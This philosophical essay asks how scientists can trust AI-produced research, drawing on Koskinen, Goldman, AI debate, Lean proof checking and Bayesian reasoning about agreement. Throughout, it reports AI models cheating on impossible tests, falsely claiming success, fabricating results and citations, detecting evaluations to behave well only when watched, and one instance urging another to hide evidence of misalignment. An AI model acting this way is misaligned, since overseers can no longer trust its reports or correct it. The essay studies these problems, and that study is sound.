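1. Scientists depend on contributions that they cannot check, and this is acceptable only if they can trust someone who is responsible for those contributions.
2. Trust is appropriate only towards agents who can answer for what they do.
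3. Scientists now depend in this way on AI systems that nobody fully understands, including the people who built them.
4. These systems cannot answer for what they do, and nobody can take full, informed responsibility for a system that nobody fully understands.

Scientists therefore depend on some things that lie outside any relationship of trust. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how AI-based science produces knowledge.

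The third premise separates AI systems from older instruments. A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but someone does, and she can trust that person. Paul Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. Koskinen thinks that many AI systems are essentially opaque to all human beings. One research team printed a small, garish patch that made image classifiers identify almost any scene containing it as a toaster. Even specialists don't entirely understand why this worked.

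Koskinen was writing about classifiers and simulations, and her argument applies unevenly to research agents. She agrees with Eamon Duede that opacity does no harm when an AI only suggests an idea and people justify it by other means. A proof is such a case, because a mathematician can check the steps without knowing how the agent found them. Much the same is true of a measured claim if the training code is open to inspection and a separate program did the scoring. A safety judgement is different, because the agent has to weigh many pieces of evidence against one another inside the model. The agent can write out its reasons afterwards, but they may not be what produced the conclusion. Human experts can't fully explain their overall judgements either, but they can be held accountable for them.

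### Reliability without responsibility

The most direct reply to Koskinen rejects her first premise. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if tests and past results show it is consistently accurate, a position called computational reliabilism. Koskinen thinks they describe scientific practice well but leave out responsibility, including responsibility for the value judgements built into a method.

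That won't persuade someone who never thought responsibility was necessary. Wilholt's HIV test example is a bigger problem for the reliabilist, because somebody has to decide which errors matter before calling a system reliable. A reader could decide this for herself if she knew the system's false positive and false negative rates. Wilholt similarly says that people can still rely, more cautiously, on a research community whose values they don't share if its standards are predictable. This could work well for an agent that grades thousands of benchmark answers. For safety judgements, measuring the error rates would require many very capable models whose real dispositions people already knew.

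### A human who signs for the whole

One could instead argue, drawing on Ronald Giere's description of the Hubble Space Telescope, that the researcher who signs the agent's paper is responsible for it. In Giere's description, the telescope, its computers and its staff together produce knowledge that no person could produce alone, but only the people are responsible, and each part has someone whose job is to know whether it is working. Koskinen replies that nobody can do this job for an essentially opaque system.

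Other philosophers have proposed that a person and her instrument can form a single extended agent. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard accept this only when the person could respond if something went wrong. A scientist will probably notice if a classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but she could easily miss a less absurd mistake. Andy Clark drops the requirement, because people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen answers that science is stricter than everyday life. Historians question recollections because they know how memory fails. Clark also expects people to take care when they first learn to use a tool, but Koskinen doubts that anyone can do this properly with a tool that even its developers don't understand.

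A signature can still be useful, because someone can be answerable for a thing without understanding it. A factory owner who must pay for the damage her machines cause has a reason to test them, even if she doesn't know how they work. A researcher who will have to retract an agent's paper if it is wrong has a reason to rerun the scoring and look at the discarded runs. She could do enough of this to sign a claim about a measured result in good conscience. But if she signs a judgement that a model is safe, she can do little more than offer to take the blame, and punishing her won't undo a catastrophe if the model causes one.

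### Predictable and correctable behaviour

A more recent reply is that people do need trust when they depend on what they can't check, but that trust doesn't require a moral agent. On this view, trust between scientists depends on their conduct being stable and on others being able to find and correct their mistakes. An AI could offer the same if it could handle cases that its instructions don't settle, did so predictably, and accepted correction. These conditions matter most when an agent has to decide what should count as misalignment, since there is no independent standard to compare its answer with. Testing a model against a definition that people have already agreed on is easier to delegate.

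This reply identifies a real advantage of AI systems. A developer who finds a fault in a model can try to correct it in every copy at once, which no university can do with its staff. But people can correct only the faults they find, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's frequent remarks that it might be in a test led Apollo to think its good behaviour there would reveal little. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look predictable and correctable in tests even though it behaves badly elsewhere. Trust in someone's character is supposed to cover what they do when nobody is checking, and the three conditions don't support that kind of trust unless someone can verify that they hold then too.

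### Science without trust

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, also rejects Koskinen's first premise, though he writes about human scientists, not AI. He defines trusting a colleague as being disposed to believe and act on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she reports. Relying on her only means assuming that she can have good reasons and is trying to have them. This is weaker than Baier's reliance because it doesn't involve expecting success. For example, a baseball manager puts a hitter in the line-up because the hitter is able to hit and is trying to. The manager doesn't assume that he will succeed, since even the best hitters rarely get a hit more than 350 times in 1,000.

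The difference affects what people do next. A lost hiker will follow directions from someone who isn't sure of them, but will ask again if he meets anyone else. Machery also discusses a senior scientist who discovered that a junior colleague had made up the data behind findings she had been presenting to others. She had stopped looking at his original data after his exciting early results. Machery says she can continue her research and rely on her colleagues without trusting them blindly, as long as she has genuine evidence that they are competent and mean to report what they have good reasons to believe.

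Machery's notion of reliance seems to suit AI agents better than trust does, because it doesn't require a source to have goodwill or a conscience. He allows that a source may try to have good reasons out of habit or self-interest. A research team could treat an agent's claim about five seeds as something that might well be true, and spend an afternoon on the next experiment before building anything on it. Reliance is less useful for a safety judgement. A baseball manager can rely on a hitter who fails two times in three because each failure does little harm. A developer deciding whether to deploy a model that could do serious harm needs more than a claim that might be true.

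Even this modest attitude requires evidence that the source is trying to have good reasons for what it asserts. With people, one common reason to doubt this is that they would gain from saying something they don't have good reasons for.

### Interests as evidence

Goldman thinks a novice who has to choose between two experts, with nothing else to go on, is justified in putting more trust in the one with no evident bias. For example, an expert whom defence lawyers regularly hire as a witness has an economic interest in giving strong testimony each time, and this can distort her opinion even when she is sincere.

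Goldman's evidence is a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies distorted their findings, because they may have sponsored trials only of drugs that already looked promising. But suppose that both groups studied equally good drugs and that the nonprofit studies were always right. Then 38 of every 100 drugs the companies studied were disappointing, but their studies reached unfavourable conclusions about at most five or so of those 38. About 33 of the other 95 drugs, or 35%, were also disappointing. On these assumptions, for a reader who learned that a company's study had found nothing unfavourable, the chance that the drug was disappointing would fall only from 38% to about 35%.

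An expert's interests are among the easier things for an outsider to find out, and journals often print a study's funding on its first page. Knowing them helps less when both experts have interests at stake, or when a whole field shares a bias. Goldman mentions that researchers might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders in order to attract funding. If they all do this, an outsider can't detect it by checking whether they agree.

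### What takes the place of an interest in an AI

Bias matters to Goldman because it can push someone's reports away from the truth. Something similar can happen to an AI even if it doesn't want money. The best-understood cause is optimisation for approval, which is training that rewards outputs that human judges or reward models rate highly, whether or not they are correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such training concentrates a model's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

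For example, suppose an agent's papers contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 50 errors and miss the other 50. Training that penalises the errors they catch might reduce the obvious ones to 10 but leave all 50 subtle ones, because reviewers rarely catch those. The reviewers now catch only 14 errors, so the agent seems much more careful, but they still miss 46.

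Human scientists also write to please reviewers, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research is optimised more heavily for approval. A reader who sees a drug company's name on a study knows which way to adjust. Bias from seeking approval is harder to adjust for, because it can push a report towards whatever the judges hoped to find or already believed. The problem should be mildest for proof claims, where judges can usually tell a good answer from a bad one if they take the time, and worst for safety judgements, where people's approval is a poor guide to correctness.

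A hidden goal would be closer to a human motive for lying. A scheming agent might report accurately on everything except the few results that bear on its goal, so its good record elsewhere would be no reason to trust those results. Bowkis and colleagues set this possibility aside because they think automated alignment research could go badly wrong even without scheming. *Reward Hacking*, describing Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists fabricated input data and citations of sources the model hadn't consulted, but records no sign of unexpected coherent goals. These are serious faults in a researcher, but they look more like attempts to finish the task than like deception for some further purpose.

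An agent may also have something like a stake in findings about itself or its successors. Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps to produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. This is like asking a researcher to referee her own student's paper. Even if the agent doesn't care about its successors, a flaw in its training could both distort its judgement and reappear in the model it is judging. There is also some evidence of behaviour that resembles protecting one's own side. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, discusses incidents that OpenAI had reported from its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. In some, the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

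The developer has a commercial interest. It trains the agent, often chooses the tests and profits if the model looks safe and useful, so a reader should treat its favourable reports somewhat as she would a drug company's study of its own drug. Unfavourable reports deserve more weight, because a company has little to gain by exaggerating its own model's faults. OpenAI, for example, says that GPT-5.6 is more inclined than its predecessor to go beyond the user's intent when coding. Developers also sometimes correct their reports publicly. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) replaced incorrect figures in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, its published report on those models' abilities and risks. The figures came from a test of how the models behave when they can't complete a task honestly.

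### Cheating on impossible tasks

Impossible tasks are useful because they separate telling the truth from appearing to succeed. The tester gives a model a programming problem that it cannot solve honestly, together with automatic tests that are supposed to check the solution. An honest model would report that it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. Anthropic also ran the test with a prompt that told the model not to cheat. Its figures for three models from 2026 were:

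| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so Anthropic may have made forty attempts in each condition. If it did, the default rates of 45% and 37.5% differ by only three attempts. The effect of the instruction on Opus 4.7 is much larger than that difference, which suggests that the model can often tell cheating from honest work but doesn't reliably avoid cheating unless someone asks it to. An instruction doesn't always help, though. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, *Reward Hacking* gives rates for Opus 4.6 of 24.0% without the instruction and 31.6% with it.

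Bowkis and colleagues also cite OpenAI for the finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. Apollo Research ran this test, and the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.4, was 7%. Anthropic counted attempts to cheat the tests, whereas Apollo counted false claims about the outcome. A model could do either without the other, so the two headline figures don't show that Claude Opus 4.7 is less honest than GPT-5.5. The rates also depend heavily on how deception is defined. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo revised its results for an earlier model using a stricter definition, which reduced the rate on its impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%.

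The 29% is the rate of false success claims on impossible tasks, not the share of all the model's success claims that are false. That share depends on how often tasks are impossible. Suppose an agent completes every feasible task and reports this truthfully, but falsely claims success on 29% of the impossible ones. If one task in ten is impossible, about 3% of its success claims will be false (0.029 out of 0.929). If half are impossible, about 22% will be. Alignment research may well be closer to the second case, since many promising alignment ideas don't work.

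Misconduct is much rarer in ordinary use. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI found that in about one in 400 real coding tasks from its own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results. OpenAI attributes this partly to "overeagerness to complete the task". Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had promoted a similar trait as a strength, describing a model that "keeps going until it’s done". Persistence is valuable when a task is feasible, but training that rewards completed tasks may also encourage a model to claim that it has completed an infeasible one.

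Even a low rate of cheating can spoil a measurement if the cheating occurs where it affects the score. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that a model completes half the time. The Decoder reported that the estimate was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

If the next model seemed to cheat less often, its developer might have made it more honest, or the model might have learned to hide its cheating from the monitors, since training can penalise only what they catch. METR says it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed a large drop in visible misconduct, and that ordinary testing before release can't settle which explanation is right. Finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

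## Checking the argument or the proof

A reader who doubts an agent's honesty can still check its argument, because a good argument supports its conclusion whoever wrote it. If she can follow the whole argument herself, it doesn't matter whether the author was sincere or had something to gain by lying, but she can rarely follow all of it.

### Two ways to learn from an argument

Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify a hearer's belief. In direct argumentative justification, the hearer has adequate grounds for accepting the premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion, and believes the conclusion on those grounds. In indirect argumentative justification, the hearer can't assess the premises but can watch how the experts argue. If one expert can answer everything a rival says and the rival can't answer back, the best explanation may be that the first expert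 knows more about the subject, which makes that expert's conclusion more likely to be true. Goldman calls this advantage in argument dialectical superiority, and he means more by it than debating skill.

A juror in a fraud trial has direct justification if she works through the invoices and adds up the missing money herself. If she can't read accounts but notices that the defence's accountant never answered the prosecution's figures, her justification is only indirect.

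The kind of justification a hearer can get from an argument depends on its premises. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, and a novice may be able to check it. Some esoteric statements use technical words she doesn't know, while she understands others but still can't assess them.

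Suppose an agent argues that its training method makes a model less deceptive, and gives four premises: the model's score on a deception benchmark rose from 0.4 to 0.7; that closes half the gap to a perfect score; none of the benchmark's questions appeared in the training data; and models that score higher on this benchmark deceive people less. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and anyone with access to the log can look up the scores. Only someone who can search the training data and recognise a reworded question can rule out contamination. Alignment researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the benchmark measures deception.

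The important premises in a specialist's argument are mostly esoteric. A novice also struggles to judge how strongly they would support the conclusion if true, and she won't know about objections that nobody has mentioned. So she usually has to judge the argument indirectly, which is part of Goldman's answer to Hardwig's pessimism about novices.

### What a ready answer is worth

Goldman suggests that quick, smooth replies may also be a sign of expertise, since they may show that the speaker has thought about the objection before. But he calls this evidence tenuous because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He also cites Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is especially untrustworthy where people will pay for a convincing one.

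A person normally needs years of study before she can answer technical objections on the spot, and people who have studied a subject for years are more often right about it. A language model can produce a fluent answer in seconds whether or not it has a good one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a listener initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to be right or wrong. Among human experts, those who are right give a convincing reply to a hard objection 90% of the time, and those who are wrong do so 20% of the time. A convincing reply should then raise her confidence that the speaker is right from 50% to about 82%. If an agent gives convincing replies 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, the same reply should raise her confidence only to about 51%. A convincing reply is weak evidence when the speaker could give one almost as easily if it were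 wrong. Optimising a model for approval could make the problem worse by teaching it which replies people find convincing.

Dialectical superiority is a more reliable sign than smoothness, because it depends on one side having no rebuttal at all. But two language models on opposite sides of a question will seldom run out of rebuttals, and a novice can't tell a rebuttal that answers an objection from one that merely comes after it.

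### Errors that people don't expect

Experts can judge many of the premises directly, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make alien mistakes, which don't resemble human errors. Reviewers may therefore miss them, even when they would be easy to correct. Their example is an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called scheming_test.py. If the model under test can see the file name, it can infer that this is a test and adjust its behavior. Even with flawless statistics, the result would then show only how the model acts when it has detected a test for scheming.

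A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer would be unlikely to look for it. Reviewers can't check everything, and they decide what to skip partly by assuming that someone who gets the hard parts right will also get the easy parts right. That assumption is less safe with an agent. Bowkis and colleagues add that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could tell from a test's style that it is a test, and a reviewer might never think to check for this.

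People may be unable to follow some AI-produced arguments, which could rest on unfamiliar concepts or on rules of thumb that a model picked up from patterns in enormous amounts of data. Such an argument would be esoteric for everybody, so Hardwig's chain of dependence would have to end with an AI.

### Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a judge watches two copies of one model argue, much as Goldman's novice watches two experts. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards whichever debater the judge picks. Each debater therefore has an incentive to find the weakest step in the other's case and show it to the judge. Unlike Goldman's novice, the judge then needs to decide only whether that step is sound.

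Suppose one debater says that the 1,024 entries in a ledger add up to £50,000, and the judge has time to look up only one entry. The other debater thinks the total is wrong and asks for the totals of the two halves. The first debater has to give two figures that add up to £50,000, so if the overall total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too. The challenger picks that half and asks for the totals of its two halves in turn. After ten rounds a single entry is left, and the judge looks it up and finds that the first debater misstated it, so she catches the false total without adding up the whole ledger. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited time can settle much harder questions through a debate than by reading one side's argument (PSPACE instead of NP, in complexity theory).

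In the ledger example, truth wins only if the challenger knows which half is wrong and wants to say so, and the judge is right about the last entry. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could exploit the need to locate the error by giving an argument with so many steps that its opponent can't say where the argument goes wrong, even knowing that the conclusion is false.

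Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the judge will always be right about the last step. A safety judgement might depend partly on how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next agent is scheming. No one can look up the answer, and experts may disagree about it. Debate still helps if such questions are easier than the original one, but alignment research has not yet settled whether they are. The answers also can't simply be added up, because they are probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think that no existing protocol combines such probabilities satisfactorily.

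Experiments on debate have given encouraging results, mostly on reading comprehension. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories that the human judges had not read. The judges answered correctly 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert, whom the experimenters had assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and judges that were weaker models 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges with neither the story nor a debate. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, which counts against the fear that persuasive machines will talk people into falsehoods.

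In these experiments the debaters could quote the story, and the judges could tell the quotations were genuine. A genuine quotation is an exoteric premise, since a judge can rely on it without knowing anything else about the story. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, with weaker models as judges. The judges clearly did better with debate than unaided when the debaters had a text the judges lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed. Debaters arguing over a measured claim could quote code and logs in the same way, but in a debate about whether a model is safe, much of the disagreement would be about what the quotations imply.

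### What a proof assistant checks

Software can check a mathematical proof without anyone judging how persuasive it is. Lean, a proof assistant, combines a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs with software that checks them. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's language and supplies a proof made of very small steps. A core program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows by fixed rules. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or assume something extra as an axiom, but Lean can list any gaps or axioms the proof depends on.

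According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the aim of formal proof is to take expertise and persuasion out of the matter. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages, which few people would ever check. A formal verification followed in November 2026. A mathematician who had believed the theorem on Helfgott's word can now believe it because a computer has checked every step, and she can run the check again herself.

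Turning an ordinary proof into a formal one is slow work, and until recently people did most of it. AI systems now do much of it, which is called autoformalisation. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September Anthropic used a swarm of agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that it had succeeded. By November Anthropic said it could do the same in 30 hours.

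Lean can't check whether the formal theorem says what its author meant. Suppose an agent proves that the honest side wins every debate whose judge meets three conditions, but it has written the third condition in a way that contradicts the first. No judge could meet all three, so the theorem is true only because it applies to no debates, and Lean would accept it. TauCetiProject, a shared Lean project, instructs its AI reviewers to look for such vacuous statements and for theorems whose formal version differs from the intended one.

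This part of the checking can be fairly small. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an OpenAI release from August 2026 that included a list of its twelve main results. The list gave the name and location of each formal theorem and the axioms it used. A mathematician who wanted to know what OpenAI had proved could read twelve statements, and the definitions they depend on, instead of 249 pages, but she would still have to know the field well enough to recognise a wrong definition.

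A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to translate. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and asked it to write this proof in Lean. The false proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model produced a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it. Lean's acceptance was therefore not evidence for the original argument.

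Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean version. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker and doesn't establish the paper's estimate. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore seems secure, but a mathematician who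 builds on the paper's stronger estimate is still trusting the model that the estimate is correct.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in full generality, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. So no program can faithfully translate every possible text, but this doesn't prevent a competent mathematician from reading one formal theorem and seeing that it matches the prose.

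Reviewers sometimes need help even with this reading. In October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. Five outside physicists reviewed it and confirmed that the Lean version, about a million lines long, proves the standard statement of the problem. But Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, and Head Topics' *OpenAI’s ‘shepherds’ affirm blockbuster physics result* adds that they used Astra to help them digest the Lean code. The kernel checks the steps without Astra, but the physicists' assurance that the code states the right theorem may depend on it a little, unless they also read the relevant definitions themselves.

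### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Some contain claimed solutions to problems that had been open for decades. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Quanta Magazine reports that about a third have formal proofs, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's own figure of about 42% of the main results.

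OpenAI began making corrections within a day. It withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said an internal audit had found the problems, whereas Infobae, relaying Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the release, but that figure includes only those that somebody had found reason to change so far.

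Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which are the majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. A full record of the failures could help a reader estimate how often the model presents an invalid proof as valid.

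Understanding the proofs has taken longer than checking them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes about the manuscript on the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The manuscript has a Lean certificate, but when she tried to read the text, she told him, "It feels like something written by someone who’s on psychedelics." She complained that it kept naming earlier work without explaining its relevance. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of the manuscripts, he would probably have deleted them.

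Most mathematicians would take writing like this as a sign of a crank. Goldman warned that polish can make a speaker seem more expert than she is, and here its absence could lead a reader to reject a correct proof. Asking another AI doesn't settle the matter either, because a reader who can't follow the proof would have to take the AI's verdict on trust too. Melissa Lee of Monash University showed one of the headline results to GPT-5.6 Sol and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*.

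At least one important result in the release, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was still unchecked by late November. The conjecture is a central problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that having the result had simplified his work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

### Is checking easier than producing?

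Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that evaluating research is generally easier than producing it. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute, while solving one takes much longer. If alignment research is similar, people could supervise agents that are better researchers than they are, because they could judge work they could not have done themselves.

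OpenAI's mathematics supports Leike's comparison when a machine does the checking. The company said its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier-Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. When people do the checking, the evidence is more mixed. They will probably read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in far less time than the decades they spent looking for one, so the comparison may still hold between human checking and human searching. But the author is now a machine that produces results in hours, and people can fall behind even if checking is the easier job. Before the October release, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had acknowledged that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

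The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks that how well people can evaluate alignment research depends on the kind of research. Some work aims only to improve a number, and anyone can see whether the number went up. In what he calls normal science, people check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct, and they have a good record of settling such questions. He puts much of alignment research in this category. Conceptual research has neither experiments nor formal proofs, so people have to evaluate it by thinking about it, as they do with philosophy and forecasts about the distant future. He finds that people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement or making clear progress in this kind of work.

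He is therefore optimistic about automating empirical and formal alignment work and more doubtful about the conceptual part. AI assistance can help a human judge, but he finds it hard to imagine it enabling the average online crowd worker to evaluate new research in string theory. He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest, for example by testing debate or studying how models behave on tasks that people can't check. If the agents are scheming, he thinks people would need stricter evaluation, because the agents might sabotage the research or withhold their best work.

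Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that the empirical work is easy to evaluate. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make the situation and how to read an ambiguous response. Together these decisions determine what the result means, even though each looks like a detail of a well-defined task. They also point out that for much of the nineteenth century physicists accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Science recovers from such mistakes because people keep testing ideas against the world. If people wrongly believe that a very capable model is safe, they could discover the mistake through a catastrophe.

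Carlsmith's optimism seems right about the parts of an experiment that someone can rerun or recalculate. Decisions about what to test are closer to what he calls conceptual research, even when they appear in the methods section of an empirical paper.

### What this ground supports in each case

Checking a proof can replace almost all trust in its author. If Lean accepts the proof without gaps or unexpected axioms, and a competent person has read the formal theorem and its definitions, a reader has good reason to believe the theorem even if an unreliable agent wrote it. She still relies on whoever read the definitions, unless she read them herself. A proof in ordinary prose deserves much less confidence until an expert has worked through it, and its style is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Neither kind of proof can show that real judges or real models meet the theorem's assumptions.

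An expert can only partly check a measured claim in this way. She can read the code, recalculate the score and decide whether the comparison was fair, and she should look for mistakes that no human colleague would make, such as a revealing file name. But she still has only the agent's testimony about how many runs there were and which ones it left out.

For a safety judgement, checking the argument is better at giving reasons for doubt than for confidence. A reviewer or rival debater may need only one discovery like scheming_test.py to remove most of the support that a test seemed to give. If they find nothing, the argument may be sound, or it may have a flaw that neither knows how to recognise. If a developer can't answer an objection, it could reasonably hold back the model, but it shouldn't release a model just because an agent has answered every objection that people thought to raise.

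## Agreement among experts and among copies of one model

A reader who can't follow an expert's argument can still check whether other experts agree with it. A patient who hears the same diagnosis from three doctors usually sees no point in visiting a fourth. A developer that wants ten more opinions on an AI agent's finding can easily get them by starting ten more copies of the agent. How strongly their agreement supports the finding depends on whether they would have disagreed if it had been false.

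### Goldman's likelihood ratio

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who consults the guru and a thousand of his followers has heard only one opinion. Some theories about combining opinions don't account for this. In a model that Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner published in 1981, a person gives positive weight to anyone whose opinion she thinks better than a random guess. Each follower then moves her a little further towards the guru's view, since the followers are as reliable as he is.

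Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show what goes wrong. A hearer who receives new evidence should multiply her odds on a hypothesis H by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. When two experts, X and Y, both say that H is true, the ratio is

[P(X says H | H) × P(Y says H | X says H, H)] / [P(X says H | not-H) × P(Y says H | X says H, not-H)]

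where the vertical bar means "given". The two terms about X alone make up the ratio she would have used if she had heard only X. Y can therefore change her confidence only through the other two terms, which give the probability that Y agrees with X when X is right and when X is wrong. A blind follower agrees with X in both cases, so both terms equal 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing.

This can happen even if Y isn't a blind follower. Suppose Y is an editor who checks X's papers only for grammar and endorses 40% of them. He may look independent because he rejects most of what X writes, but he endorses true and false papers at the same rate. The two terms are therefore both 0.4 and cancel out. Goldman calls someone like this a non-discriminating reflector.

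Y's agreement with X adds evidence for a hypothesis H only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. In that case Y is at least partly conditionally independent of X. Full conditional independence means that once the truth about H is fixed, X's report doesn't change the probability of Y's report. Two good witnesses can meet this condition and still agree most of the time, because they both saw what happened.

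Goldman concludes that a novice often has little reason to side with the larger of two groups of experts, since the smaller group may be more reliable or its members less dependent on one another. He wouldn't think that a novice should believe creationists just because they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

### Why unanimity can lower confidence

Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and then sees the results of some honesty tests. Each test gives a favourable report with probability 0.8 if the model is honest and 0.2 if it isn't. One favourable report multiplies her odds by four, which raises her probability that the model is honest from 50% to 80%. If the tests are conditionally independent, ten favourable reports multiply her odds by 4¹⁰, to about a million to one in favour of honesty.

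Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that all the tests share a flaw that makes every report favourable whatever the truth. Perhaps they use the same format, and the model may have learned to recognise it. The probability of *n* favourable reports out of *n* is then

- 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1 if the model is honest
- 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1 if the model is dishonest

| Unanimous favourable reports | Confidence if independent | Confidence with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
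|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 66% |
| 20 | higher still | 52% |

Her confidence that the model is honest rises with the first three favourable reports and falls with each one after that. Even an honest model has only about an 11% chance of passing all ten tests if they work properly, whereas it is certain to pass if they share the flaw. Ten passes therefore raise the probability of the flaw from 10% to about 67%. If the flaw is present, the reports are uninformative and her confidence should return to 50%. One unfavourable report would reassure her, because it would rule out the flaw. With nine favourable reports and one unfavourable one, the odds would be about 65,000 to one in favour of honesty.

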